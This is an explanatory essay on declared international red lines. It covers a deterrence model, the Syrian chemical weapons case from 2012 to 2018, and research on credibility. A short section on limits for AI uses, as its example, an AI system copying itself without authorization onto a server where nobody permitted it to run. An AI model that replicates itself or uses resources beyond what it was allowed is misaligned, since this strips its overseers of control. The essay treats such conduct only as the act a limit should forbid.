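# What happens after a declared international red line is crossed, from Syria to limits on AI

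## What a red line consists of, and the two forms an AI limit could take

A red line is a declared limit on another party's conduct, with a stated or implied response if that party crosses it. The phrase took on this meaning in the 1970s and has largely displaced the older "line in the sand". States draw red lines in many kinds of dispute, especially over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In August 2012 President Barack Obama warned the Syrian government against using its chemical weapons. Five weeks later the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a chart of Iran's uranium enrichment at the United Nations General Assembly. If the other party crosses the line, the declared response may come in full, in part or not at all. Campaigners now ask governments to set such limits for artificial intelligence. The wording of a limit would affect whether anyone could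 show that it had been crossed, and so whether a response would follow.

### The parts of a red line

*Crossing the Red Line*, a study by Robinson, Diehl and Pack of how international law constrains red-line threats, treats a red line as a message with four required parts: a declarer (the study uses "sender"), a target, a forbidden act and a threatened consequence. The declarer, which may be one state or a group, tells the target that the act may bring punishment or some other response. A prohibition with no threatened consequence is not a red line in this sense, though it may be a perfectly good rule.

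Those who declare a red line often leave one of its parts vague. In 2012 the Obama administration singled out enriching uranium above 90 percent, the usual level for weapons, as the decisive sign that Iran was trying to build a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) objected that, by naming no other sign, the administration seemed willing to tolerate work on warhead design and testing. It also thought that how the US would respond if Iran crossed the line mattered as much as where the line was, and officials had said little about the response except that all options were on the table.

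Nine years later neither part was much clearer. President Joe Biden had promised that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon on his watch, and his envoy Robert Malley had said that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's advances came "too close for comfort". Brewer and Miller (2021) pointed out in *A Redline for Iran?* that Iran was by then enriching to 60 percent and could probably make enough material for a bomb in about a month. A missile-ready weapon would take a year or two more, but that later work is harder to detect and stop because inspectors do not track it. A line drawn at the finished weapon is easy to state, but the declarer may therefore learn of the crossing too late. A line at "too close for comfort" comes earlier, but nobody outside the White House could say where it was.

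In *Putin Has No Red Lines*, Nigel Gould-Davies objects to the metaphor itself, writing about Russia's war in Ukraine. The metaphor implies that a state has defined limits to what it will accept from others, Gould-Davies argues, and so leads Western governments to look for the point at which Moscow would escalate. This is a fair objection to guessing at another government's unspoken limits. It is weaker against a limit that a government has announced, although an announcement does not settle what the government will do if the limit is crossed.

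### Before and after a crossing

Preventing a first crossing is a different task from responding to one that has already happened. Robinson and colleagues use the standard distinction between deterrent threats, which aim to keep things as they are, and compellent threats, which demand a change. A deterrent red line can stand for decades while the declarer does nothing, but a compellent one usually has a deadline, as when Turkey demanded in 1998 that Syria expel the Kurdish armed group PKK.

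Most red lines people argue about begin as deterrent threats. Once the target crosses the line, the threat has failed to deter that act, and the declarer has to decide whether to punish the target, demand that it undo what it did, or let the matter go. In *When Redlines Fail*, Altman and Powers (2022) list first among the difficulties of redlines that the adversary can simply ignore them, but they still do not think governments should give them up.

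When a target stays behind a red line, an observer cannot tell whether the threat was the reason, since the target may never have wanted to cross. After a crossing, there is at least a record of what the declarer did next, so crossed lines are more useful for studying what determines whether a declarer responds. They are also a skewed sample, because they exclude the threats that worked.

### A simple model of the response

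Three things have to happen before a crossing meets its response. Somebody has to notice it. Somebody then has to establish it publicly, which includes attribution, the finding of who was responsible. And the declarer, often a group of states, then has to act. Write d for the chance that a crossing is noticed, e for the chance that a noticed crossing is publicly established, and a for the chance that the group acts on an established one. The chance of a response is then

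p = d × e × a

Let B be what the target gains by crossing and C what the response would cost it. A target that calculates holds back if

p × C > B

Suppose, using invented numbers, that d = 0.8, e = 0.6 and a = 0.5, so p, the chance of a response, is 0.24. If the target would gain 10 by crossing and lose 40 from a response, its expected loss is 0.24 × 40 = 9.6. That is less than the gain, so it crosses. If better inspection raises e to 0.7, p rises to 0.28 and the expected loss to 11.2, so the target holds back. The declarers are no more willing to punish than before, but they have become somewhat better at proving what happened.

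Because the three chances multiply, a small increase raises the expected cost most when it is made to the lowest of them. Adding 0.1 to d in the first case would bring the expected cost to 10.8, while adding 0.1 to a would bring it to 11.52. A very low chance also limits what raising the others can achieve. If the group would act on only one established crossing in five, perfect detection and perfect proof would still give an expected cost of 8, which is too low to stop this target from crossing.

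Deterrence depends on the target's estimate of p, the chance that the threatened response will follow a crossing. From here on, credibility means that estimate. It can be wrong in either direction, so a declarer that intends to act may fail to deter because the target does not believe it, and a bluff may work for years.

C covers only the cost that the response would add. Robinson and colleagues note that declarers tend to turn to red lines after sanctions have already failed, so the target may have little left to lose from further sanctions. They put Iran and Syria in that position. In the first case above, a slightly harsher threat that raised C from 40 to 42 would be enough if nothing else changed. But a harsher response is usually harder to carry out because it needs more partners and better legal cover, and a target that knows this will lower its estimate of a. If the declarers doubled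 C to 80 and a fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected cost would drop from 9.6 to about 7.7, and the harsher threat would deter less than the original one.

The same chain gives the chance of a response once a crossing has been noticed or proven. In the first example, the chance is e × a, or 0.3, after somebody has noticed the crossing. Even after public proof, it is only a, or 0.5. A group that is good at finding violations can still be poor at responding to them.

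### What the model leaves out

The condition p × C > B describes a party that weighs a gain against a risk and then decides whether to cross the line. Its largest omission is crossings that the party did not choose, such as an accident, a subordinate acting without orders, or a machine doing something its operators did not intend. A threat can still have some effect in these cases, but only beforehand, by making the target more careful.

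That effect may be weak. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of an accidental crossing from 0.10 to 0.02. Under the example's stronger threat, which has an expected cost of 11.2, the precaution saves the target 0.08 × 11.2, or about 0.9. If the precaution costs 1, a target that cares only about the penalty will not take it, even though the same threat was enough to deter a deliberate crossing. A target that would itself suffer from the accident has a further reason to take care, which may well matter more than the threat. The weak effect on accidents is a serious gap for AI, because no government or company would order many of the events people fear.

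The model also assumes that a target that stays behind the line will not be punished. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work on coercion underlies most of this literature, stressed that a threat comes with an assurance that compliance will avert the punishment. If declarers sometimes punish a target that has not crossed, complying becomes less attractive. If f is the chance of such a mistaken response, the target holds back only if (p − f) × C exceeds B. With p at 0.28 and f at 0.05, the left side is 0.23 × 40 = 9.2, which is less than B, so the target that better inspection had deterred now crosses. A rule that readily allows punishment on doubtful evidence can therefore undo its own deterrent effect.

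A target can also get most of what it wants without crossing the line. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes crises as contests in which one side tries to take something outright, leaving the other to accept the loss or fight, and the other side draws red lines to prevent this. He collected every such seizure of territory since 1918 and found that two-thirds were aimed at gray areas, such as an island between two countries or an unclear stretch of border. His evidence is about land, but the incentive he describes exists wherever a line has an unclear edge, and a technical limit can have many unclear edges. In the model, a target that exploits one keeps part of B and faces almost no p.

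### Two forms of limit on AI

A categorical limit forbids a kind of system, capability or act, whatever its estimated risk. One example is a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without authorization. A system that copies itself onto a server where nobody permitted it to run breaks this ban, even if the copy was unlikely to hurt anyone.

A probability ceiling forbids activity whose estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is above a stated number, such as one in a thousand per year. A developer may build any kind of system as long as the estimate stays below that number, and must stop if the estimate rises above it. Nobody can observe a probability directly, so judging whether a developer has exceeded the ceiling depends on someone's estimate.

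In the model, the choice between the copying ban and the ceiling primarily affects e. Under the ban, investigators have to establish that an event happened, for which there may be logs and witnesses, and they may have to settle an argument about what counted as authorization. Under the ceiling, they have to establish that a number exceeds the limit, when the two sides may have calculated that number differently. That looks like a clear advantage for the ban. But the ceiling also applies to dangers that no drafter thought to list, while a developer can get around a ban by building something equally dangerous that its wording does not cover, which is the gray area Altman described.

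*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the categorical form to the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks are intolerable and that managing them is not enough. The paper finds that the thresholds now used for AI are mostly qualitative or tied to capabilities. The phrase "meaningful uplift", for example, when applied to help with making a biological weapon, identifies the right danger but is too loose to enforce consistently. One remedy the paper reviews would turn such thresholds into measurable probabilities, which could then trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. The paper also describes a proposal to use both forms together, with firm guarantees against a few unacceptable events and probabilistic assessment for everything else.

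The best-known request to governments is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the United Nations in September 2025. It calls for an international agreement by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior staff at AI companies. As of October 2026, no binding global limit of either form exists. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights binds only the states that join it and does not regulate the technology itself. The European Union bans certain uses of AI outright, but only within its borders.

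The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines an AI red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behavior too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. This is a categorical limit. The campaign gives a ban on unauthorized self-replication as one example, but endorses no particular line. Its definition doesn't include a consequence for crossing the line, though the campaign wants robust enforcement and suggests a treaty, national regulators that can impose severe penalties, and an international body to verify compliance. It is still unclear what other states would do if one government declined to penalize its own leading developer. The states best placed to declare such a limit are also home to the companies it would bind, so several states would be targets of the limit they declared.

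## The Syrian chemical weapons line, 2012 to 2018

In the summer of 2012 Bashar al-Assad's government was fighting a civil war that had begun the year before. It held a large stock of chemical weapons, including mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX. Over the next six years its forces used chemical weapons hundreds of times. The United States threatened a strike in 2013 but did not carry it out, then struck in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. People still disagree about whether the 2013 response failed, partly because some count attacks and others count tonnes of chemicals destroyed.

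### What Obama said in August 2012

At a White House press briefing on 20 August 2012, a reporter asked Obama whether he envisioned using the US military in Syria, if only to keep the chemical weapons safe. According to the White House transcript, Obama replied that he had not ordered military engagement "at this point", but that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would be a red line and would change his calculus. When the reporter followed up, Obama added that there would be "enormous consequences".

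Obama probably improvised the wording, since aides later told reporters that the phrase had surprised them. But the warning behind it was older. He said in the same answer that his government had already told every player in the region where it stood, and that it had a range of contingency plans.

Of the four parts of a red line, the declarer and the target were clear, but the prohibited act and the response were not. "A whole bunch" was not a defined amount, and it was unclear whether one shell would count. Moving stocks between depots seemed to count as well, although an army might do that to keep them out of rebel hands. Within a couple of minutes, Obama said both that crossing the line would change his calculus, which committed him only to reconsider, and that there would be "enormous consequences", which promised much more. He repeated the warning in December 2012, this time speaking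 only of use, and again did not say what the consequences would be.

### Eight months of small attacks

The first recorded attack came on 23 December 2012, in the city of Homs. The fullest published count is in *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. Schneider and Lütkefend reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks in Syria up to April 2018 and accepted 336, each backed by at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones. Thirty-three of these came before the large attack of August 2013, and they attribute all 33 to the government. They identify sarin in eight, but could not establish the agent in most of the rest. They warn that reporting in those early months was haphazard, because Syrian medical staff had little training in recognizing a chemical attack, so the true number may well be higher.

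On 25 April 2013 the White House wrote to senators that US intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the Syrian government had used sarin on a small scale. In an exchange that the Washington Examiner published, reporters asked Obama whether Syria had crossed the red line. He answered that an intelligence assessment of possible use "doesn't tell us when they were used, how they were used", and that he wanted confirmation and strong evidence first. A few days later he called confirmed use a "game changer". When a reporter asked whether that meant military action, he said it meant that "we would have to rethink the range of options". The Los Angeles Times (2013) ran the headline *Obama’s ‘red line’ on Syria grows softer*.

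In June the administration said it now had high confidence that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, and it announced military support for the opposition. Obama's threat was vague enough that he could present this support as a response, but it fell far short of the "enormous consequences" he had warned of. *Nowhere to Hide* counts some two dozen chemical attacks by Syrian forces between the first recorded one and that announcement, and no foreign government had used force against them in response.

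Outsiders cannot know whether Syrian commanders were deliberately testing the line, but small attacks suited the wording of the threat. Each was too small to clearly count as "a whole bunch" and left enough doubt about the facts for Washington to ask for more evidence. Altman's work on territorial seizures describes the same behavior at unclear stretches of border.

### Ghouta and the strike that did not come

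In the early hours of 21 August 2013, a year and a day after Obama's remark, rockets carrying sarin hit opposition-held suburbs of Damascus, mostly in the area known as Ghouta. The American government published its findings on 30 August (American Institute in Taiwan, *The Syrian Government’s Use of Chemical Weapons*, 2013). The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government’s Use of Chemical Weapons* gave a preliminary count of 1,429 dead, including at least 426 children. In under three hours, three hospitals had taken in about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve agent poisoning. The American government had "high confidence" that the Syrian government was responsible, which it described as the strongest position US intelligence could take short of confirmation.

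Other counts of the dead were lower, but still too high for anyone to dismiss the attack as minor. British intelligence estimated at least 350 deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Syria* (2013) reported that hundreds of civilians were killed, and also concluded that government forces were very probably responsible.

The American and British governments prepared to strike within days. On 29 August, before the United States had published its assessment, the British House of Commons rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272. The government had promised a second vote before any attack, so the motion would not have authorized one, but Prime Minister David Cameron said he would respect the result, and Britain dropped out. On 31 August Obama announced that he had decided to use force but would first ask Congress to approve it.

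Obama had not promised in 2012 to seek anyone's approval for a strike, and Congress's approval was far from certain. A Senate committee voted 10 to 7 in favor, but neither house held a full vote, and the Washington Institute, a think tank that harshly criticized the outcome, thought Congress had been about to refuse. Public opinion depended on how the question was asked. Obama conceded at the G-20 summit in St Petersburg that the strike was unpopular (Time, *Obama Admits Public Opposition To Syria Strike*). But another Washington Institute analysis, which argued for a limited strike, cited an NBC poll of 30 August in which half of Americans were willing to support one.

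During these weeks the administration changed its account of the line. In a press conference that Outlook India transcribed, Obama said "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line", because nearly every government had joined the treaty that forbids chemical weapons. The treaty does forbid any use, which makes it a categorical limit in the sense used here. Obama's own statement a year earlier was weaker because it implied a minimum amount without specifying it. Syria had not joined the treaty, but it had long been a party to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which also bans the use of poison gas in war.

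The planned punishment kept getting smaller. Officials told reporters that the aim was to stop deaths from chemical attacks, not to save lives in the war generally. Time noted that more than 110,000 people had already died in the war, only a small fraction of them from chemicals. On 9 September, Secretary of State John Kerry tried to reassure a war-weary public by saying the strike would be "unbelievably small", a message that presumably reached Assad too.

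At the same press conference in London, Kerry told a reporter that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad was not about to do it. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea that day, and Syria accepted it. Obama put off the strike. On 14 September Kerry and Lavrov agreed on a framework for removing and destroying the arsenal. On 27 September, five weeks after the attack, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to disarm by the middle of 2014 but left any penalty for non-compliance for the Council to decide later.

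### What the agreement removed and what Syria kept

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and the ingredients for making them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, supervised the removal together with the UN. Ships carried the last of the declared chemicals out of the port of Latakia in June 2014. No one had previously moved an arsenal of this size out of a country during a civil war. By August an American ship had neutralized the most dangerous chemicals at sea, and in January 2016 the OPCW announced that contractors had destroyed the rest.

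Inspectors could remove only what Syria declared or what they found themselves. The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to check the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly over the following years as inspectors found traces of undeclared agents. Stronger evidence came after Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. UN-mandated investigators concluded that the sarin's makers had most likely used an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile, so some of that stockpile had probably never left the country.

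Assad fell in December 2024. Within days Israel bombed sites that it believed held chemical weapons, which may have destroyed evidence as well as any weapons there. The new Syrian government let OPCW inspectors in, and in March 2025 its foreign minister promised in The Hague to destroy anything left of the program. The OPCW said that year that there were more than 100 suspected chemical weapons sites beyond those Assad's government had declared. A search of any one of them may find munitions, a few documents, or nothing. But the OPCW's suspicion confirms that inspectors who had worked on the file for a decade did not believe they had seen the whole program.

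The deal destroyed nearly all the chemical weapons Syria declared. The size of its actual arsenal is still not settled, but the agreement probably removed most of what Syria had in 2013. If hundreds of tonnes had remained usable, one would expect sarin to have appeared more often in the following years than it did.

### The attacks that followed

The attacks stopped for almost four months after Ghouta. The list in *Nowhere to Hide* has no incident between 29 August and 22 December 2013, when the threat of a strike was fresh and inspectors were starting work in the country. The attacks then resumed, and in April 2014, while ships were still removing the declared chemicals, Syrian helicopters began dropping barrels of chlorine on towns in Hama province. Schneider and Lütkefend count at least 43 such attacks there within three months.

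Chlorine was the obvious substitute. Water companies use it, and the convention forbids it only as a weapon, so a state may own as much as it likes. It is cheap and needs no specialist to handle it. It is also far less lethal than sarin, so an attack was less likely to make headlines abroad. Medical workers attributed 188 deaths directly to chlorine over the whole war, and recorded more than 5,000 injuries. The sarin attack on Ghouta killed hundreds or more in one night. Chlorine accounted for 89 percent of the cases in which Schneider and Lütkefend could identify the agent.

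The following counts come from the incident list in their study and exclude the eight attacks it attributes to the Islamic State group.

| Period | Government attacks | Of these, listed as sarin | Attacks per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 to 28 August 2013 | 37 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 29 August to 22 December 2013 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 December 2013 to 7 April 2017 | 252 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 8 April 2017 to 7 April 2018 | 39 | 0 | 3.3 |

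Chemical attacks continued after the red line incident of August 2013, at roughly the old frequency and mostly with a different chemical. The government carried out about 5.3 attacks a month after the incident, including the four quiet months, against 4.5 before. Since early attacks were more likely to go unrecorded, the real increase may be smaller, or there may have been none. Commentators often cite the finding that about 90 percent of the attacks came after the incident. This is correct, but it exaggerates the change because the later period is nearly seven times as long as the earlier one.

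Sarin attacks became rare after Ghouta. The study lists ten in the five months up to and including Ghouta, but only one in the more than three years that followed. That attack was in February 2015, and its evidence is in the weakest of the three grades the study accepts. Six more sarin attacks are listed between December 2016 and April 2017.

### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017 killed more than 80 people. Three days later, President Donald Trump ordered a strike with 59 cruise missiles on Shayrat, the air base that US officials said the attacking aircraft had used. He acted without a vote in Congress, and no wider war followed. The United States had warned Russia, which had troops in Syria, before the strike.

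The study lists no sarin attack after that date, but chlorine attacks continued. There were four more chemical attacks before the end of that month and 39 in the year after the strike, compared with 63 in the year before. But many of those 63 were part of the battle for Aleppo, which ended in December 2016, months before the strike.

The last of the 39 was at Douma, near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. A helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders onto apartment buildings where families were sheltering in the basements, and at least 43 people died. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired about a hundred missiles at three sites linked to the chemical program. Their governments now said they would respond militarily to chlorine as well. *Nowhere to Hide*, published in February 2019, records no chemical attack after Douma. The US government later alleged one further use of chlorine,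 in Latakia province in May 2019.

Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that the United States and its allies restored deterrence each time, against sarin in 2017 and against chlorine in 2018, without being drawn into a larger conflict with Damascus. The sarin claim has good support, although a shortage of sarin would produce the same record. The chlorine claim is harder to judge because Douma surrendered the day after the attack, and the siege warfare around Damascus in which the government had used so much chlorine soon ended. But government forces also fought a long and brutal offensive in Idlib province in 2019 and early 2020. They had attacked the province with chlorine 58 times in about four months in 2015, yet the only notable allegation during the later offensive was the one in neighboring Latakia. This contrast is the best evidence that the 2018 strikes had an effect, although the war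 had also changed in other ways, above all through the Russian air force.

### The case that 2013 was a failure

On the first reading, Obama made a threat, Assad openly ignored it, and nothing happened to him. The Washington Institute called the outcome "a brilliant victory for Assad". He had avoided a strike and kept some of his sarin. The removal of the rest also protected him, because the United States needed his government in place to hand over the chemicals. He could prolong that protection by controlling the pace of removal.

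When chlorine attacks began in Hama in the spring of 2014, journalists documented them almost immediately, and one newspaper had soil samples tested within three weeks. Governments responded by referring the matter to investigators. Schneider and Lütkefend argue that this response confirmed to Damascus that Obama had meant his red line as a way to stay out of the Syrian war. In their view, a single salvo at the helicopter fleet in 2014 would have disrupted both the chemical attacks and much of the conventional bombing, because the same helicopters delivered both. The later strikes also weaken the main argument against acting in 2013, which was the risk of escalation. Trump attacked twice without starting the war that Obama had feared.

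The attacks also worked. Rebel commanders told the researchers that they lost more because they could not protect civilians than because they could not hold the front. A negotiator from Douma said that after the final attack, fear of another and "the absence of any international deterrent" renewed the pressure to give up. If these accounts are right, the 188 deaths from chlorine understate the effect of the gas, because people who had never breathed it also fled or surrendered.

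### The case that 2013 was a success

On the second reading, a threat is meant to change what the other side does, so a declarer who gets that result without firing has done better than one who has to fire. Before August 2013, Syria had not officially admitted to having a chemical arsenal for use in its civil war and had refused for decades to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined within weeks of a threatened strike, and its declared stock was gone within a year. A bombing raid could not have achieved this, because bombing chemical depots risks releasing their contents and planners would not have known where all the depots were. The strikes of 2017 and 2018 destroyed some buildings and aircraft, but no comparable quantity of chemicals.

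Without the deal, the arsenal could have done much more harm. About 1,300 tonnes of agents and ingredients would have stayed in Syria while the Islamic State group was overrunning army bases. The government would have had large amounts of sarin available at Aleppo and in Idlib, where it used any means it thought it could get away with. People who regard the deal as a failure tend to compare the outcome with a Syria free of chemical attacks, while its defenders compare it with a Syria that still had the stockpile after a limited strike.

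Defense Priorities, a think tank that generally opposes American military intervention, doubts that such a strike would have made much difference. It argues that it is easy to imagine missiles landing without changing Assad's decisions or stopping the civil war. The events of 2017 give this argument some support, since chlorine attacks continued after missiles landed that year. Defense Priorities also objects that acting alone would have meant bypassing Congress, which it believes the constitution required Obama to consult, but this objection concerns who should decide rather than whether the threat worked.

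### Why the threat of air strikes was not enough

Both readings tend to assume that Assad's behavior depended mainly on whether he thought the Americans meant it. Bowen, Moran and Knopf (2020) dispute this in *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons*. They divide the events of 2012 and 2013 into attempts to deter, which failed several times, and an attempt to compel, which they rate a partial success because Syria gave up much of its stockpile. Their subtitle refers to the limits of a "resolve plus bombs" formula, the belief that a government can coerce another by showing it is willing to act and threatening air strikes.

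The three researchers found that compelling Syria was easier than deterring it, the reverse of what most theorists of coercion would predict. Compelling should be harder because a leader who gives something up under pressure does so in public, whereas one who is deterred can pretend he never meant to act. Knopf told Middlebury, where he teaches, that "in Syria, exactly the opposite happened". The researchers have since extended the study to the Trump years in a book, *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*. Quillen (2026) welcomed it in a review as a rich case study of the most serious challenge to the nonproliferation regime this century.

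Part of the answer is that Assad's government was fighting for survival. In August 2013, the US government assessed that his forces used chemical weapons mainly to break a stalemate in places they had failed to take by other means, and that frustration over the Damascus suburbs may have led to the Ghouta attack. The United States treated chemical weapons as a separate category that deserved a separate threat, but for the Syrian government this was, as Schneider and Lütkefend put it, "a distinction without a difference", because gas was one more way to drive civilians out of rebel areas, alongside sieges and barrel bombs.

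The model from the previous section can show the difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a limited strike would mean a loss of 20 for Assad and that he puts the chance of one at 0.4, so his expected loss is 8. If chemical attacks are worth 25 to him in a war he might lose, the threat does not deter him. Even a certain strike would not, since 20 is less than 25. Now suppose he can avoid the strike by handing over his declared stock, which is worth only 5 to him because he can hide some of it and replace the rest with chlorine. The same expected loss of 8 is then enough to make him comply. A threat can therefore fail to prevent an attack but still secure the stockpile, with no change in anyone's resolve.

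This also explains why the offer mattered as much as the threat. Before August 2013, Washington had told Assad that he must step down and, separately, that he must not use gas. While the first demand stood, the second lacked the assurance that Schelling stressed. The Russian-backed September agreement provided that assurance, at least while the weapons were being removed. Russia had reason to press Syria to accept, since it wanted to prevent an American strike on its ally. Nobody outside the two governments can say how much of the result came from the American threat and how much from Russian pressure, though it is hard to see why Moscow would have pressed Syria without the threat.

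Resolve still had some effect. The lull in the autumn of 2013 coincided with the only period when Assad had good reason to expect a military strike, and sarin disappeared from the list after a strike. In the model's terms, Assad lost little by giving up sarin while he still had chlorine, so a modest strike could outweigh that loss. He would have lost more by giving up chemical attacks altogether. The 2017 strike followed a sarin attack, after three years in which chlorine had brought no military response. A Syrian officer could reasonably have concluded that using sarin now crossed the line but using chlorine did not.

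Each reading is therefore partly right. The threat of force in 2013 helped remove a very large quantity of chemical weapons, which no realistic bombing campaign would have done, and the critics have not shown that a strike that year would have stopped the attacks. But the agreement did not stop them either, and its defenders cannot blame this entirely on hidden sarin, because most of the later attacks used chlorine, which Syria was free to own. The failure to use force in 2014 is harder to excuse than in 2013. By then Syria had joined the treaty and was violating it repeatedly, the evidence was public within weeks, and governments were no longer choosing between a strike and a better offer. None of them used force over the violations for the next three years.

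## Why a target believes or doubts the threat

When Syrian forces resumed chemical attacks at the end of 2013, their commanders had to guess whether the United States would respond this time. They could consider what Washington had done about earlier attacks, what the United States would gain and risk by striking, and how much trouble Obama would face at home if he let another attack pass. Political scientists have built an account of credibility on each kind of evidence. They call them reputation, present interests, and audience costs, which are the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and not carrying it out.

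All of them bear on a, the chance that the declarer acts on an established crossing. Let K be what acting would cost the declarer, including the risk of a wider war. Let V be what it would gain from the response itself, R the future credibility it would save by acting, and H the political price at home that it would avoid. The declarer carries out the threat if

V + R + H > K

The target cannot see these amounts and has to estimate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 10, R is 2 and K is 15. If H is 1, the left side is 13 and the declarer does nothing. If H is 6, the left side is 18 and the declarer acts. A target that misjudged only the domestic politics could therefore wrongly predict whether the declarer will act.

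### Whether a record of backing down counts

In the spring of 2013, after the first reports of sarin, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Syria, Iran, and American Credibility* warned that inaction in Syria would weaken American threats against Iran. The Obama administration had used phrases like "unacceptable" and "all options are on the table" about both countries. If nothing followed those phrases in Syria, Iranian leaders would see no danger of attack and no need to negotiate seriously. But Iran signed an interim nuclear agreement that November, less than three months after Obama put off the strike. Sanctions and a newly elected Iranian president probably explain most of Iran's willingness to sign, and Iranian leaders may still have taken American threats less seriously after Syria.

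In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer gave a psychological reason to doubt that backing down makes a state's later threats less credible. People tend to attribute the other side's conduct to its character when they dislike it and to its circumstances when they welcome it. A target welcomes a retreat by the state that drew the red line, so it tends to conclude that the state had no good option, and does not count on another retreat. If Mercer is right, a state can easily get a reputation for toughness among its adversaries but will rarely get one for weakness.

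Daryl Press used records of what leaders said in private to test whether backing down makes a country's later threats less credible. His *Calculating Credibility* (2005) covers German judgments of Britain and France before the Second World War, and Western judgments of the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, twice set a deadline for the Western powers to give way over Berlin, then let it pass. Press found that Western officials nevertheless took him more seriously over time, because Soviet nuclear power was growing. The best-known evidence on the other side is Hitler's remark to his generals in August 1939 that his enemies were "little worms" whom he had seen at Munich, where Britain and France had given way the year before. Press answers that German leaders' discussions dealt mostly with the military weakness of Britain and France.

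These books mainly study crises that had already begun, so they may understate the effect of reputation by leaving out any leaders it deterred from starting one. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo's statistical study *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) looked instead at which countries got into disputes, and found that those that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges afterwards. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* offers a way to reconcile this with Press's finding. Before a crisis, a potential challenger has little to go on except how a country has behaved elsewhere. Once the crisis is under way, military preparations and diplomacy provide fresher evidence, so the past matters less.

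A reputation may also attach to a leader more than to a country. Danielle Lupton argues in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) that foreign leaders judge a new counterpart by what he says and does early in his term, as Khrushchev did with John F. Kennedy in 1961. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth found that personal reputations matter more when the leader has more influence over policy. Schneider and Lütkefend date the return of sarin to December 2016, when Trump had won the election but Obama was still in office, which weakens the case for reading the sarin attack of April 2017 as Assad's test of a new American president.

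Frank Harvey and John Mitton argue in *Fighting for Credibility* (2016) that Assad and his Russian ally took the threat of August 2013 seriously because the United States had carried out similar threats in the Balkans and Iraq. If they are right, America's reputation for carrying out threats helped to produce the Syria deal, although critics say the deal ruined that reputation.

Some of the effect of reputation may come from what each side thinks the other believes. A government that comes to think its opponent is more resolved may become less willing to fight, and the opponent may notice this and become bolder. Allan Dafoe, Remco Zwetsloot and Matthew Cebul tested this with a survey experiment in *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* (2021). They attribute a large part of the reputational effect they measured to beliefs about beliefs. A government may therefore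 have reason to protect its reputation even if Mercer is right about how people judge a retreat, so long as both sides expect reputations to matter.

A record seems to count most before a crisis has started and when the target can expect the same leader to face much the same choice again. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than the one politicians usually make. In Syria after the spring of 2014, the same American president faced one chlorine attack after another. The dispute with Iran involved different weapons and much higher stakes for the United States.

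### Interests and power

Press argues that a target believes a threat if the declarer has the power to carry it out without unacceptable losses and enough at stake to want to. In the inequality, this means the target compares V with K and gives little weight to R or H. Much of Syria's conduct fits this explanation. The United States had few direct interests in the Syrian war, so Assad had good reason to doubt that it would risk much to punish small attacks.

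A state deciding whether to carry out a threat has to consider how the target could retaliate. Kim and Martín (2021), in *At the Brink of Nuclear War*, apply this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, starting from recent deterrence research that finds nuclear punishment infeasible in most cases, partly because the opponent could still strike back. A defender in that position has trouble making its threat believable, however strongly it feels about the line. McManus, in *Statements of Resolve*, argues that public statements influence adversaries most when the leader has both the weapons and the domestic support to follow through. Obama had the weapons in September 2013, but Assad could see him losing votes in Congress.

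By the same reasoning, a string of unenforced lines is limited evidence about the next one. Western governments gave Ukraine tanks, F-16 aircraft and missiles after Russian threats, and Russia did not attack a NATO country in return. DePetris (2024), in *The claim that Russia doesn't possess any solid red lines*, criticizes commentators who concluded from this that the West could do almost anything. Each of those crossings may have mattered less to Moscow than avoiding a war with NATO. A larger one could raise V enough to change Russia's decision, and the earlier record would not show this in advance. Gould-Davies shares the premise that Russia has at each moment only a range of options and a view of their risks and benefits, but he argues for a bolder policy in which Western governments work to change that view. He points out that the Soviet position in 1962 shifted within days.

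Present interests do not fully explain American actions in Syria. A strike in 2017 was riskier than one in 2013 because Russian forces had been in Syria since 2015, and American interests there had hardly grown. Yet Trump ordered a strike within three days of the sarin attack. The most obvious difference was the president, which a target would have missed if it considered only power and national interests.

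### The price at home

James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that a leader who publicly threatens and then backs down loses more at home than one who never made the threat. Only a leader who is fairly willing to fight would take that risk, so the target can treat the threat as evidence of that willingness. The threat may also commit a leader who was not willing to fight before, if the domestic loss from backing down becomes large enough to make fighting the better option. Fearon expected democracies to benefit most, because voters can remove a leader, and to win more crises with fewer steps of escalation. But if both sides commit themselves publicly before either learns how determined the other is, these domestic pressures can lead them into a war.

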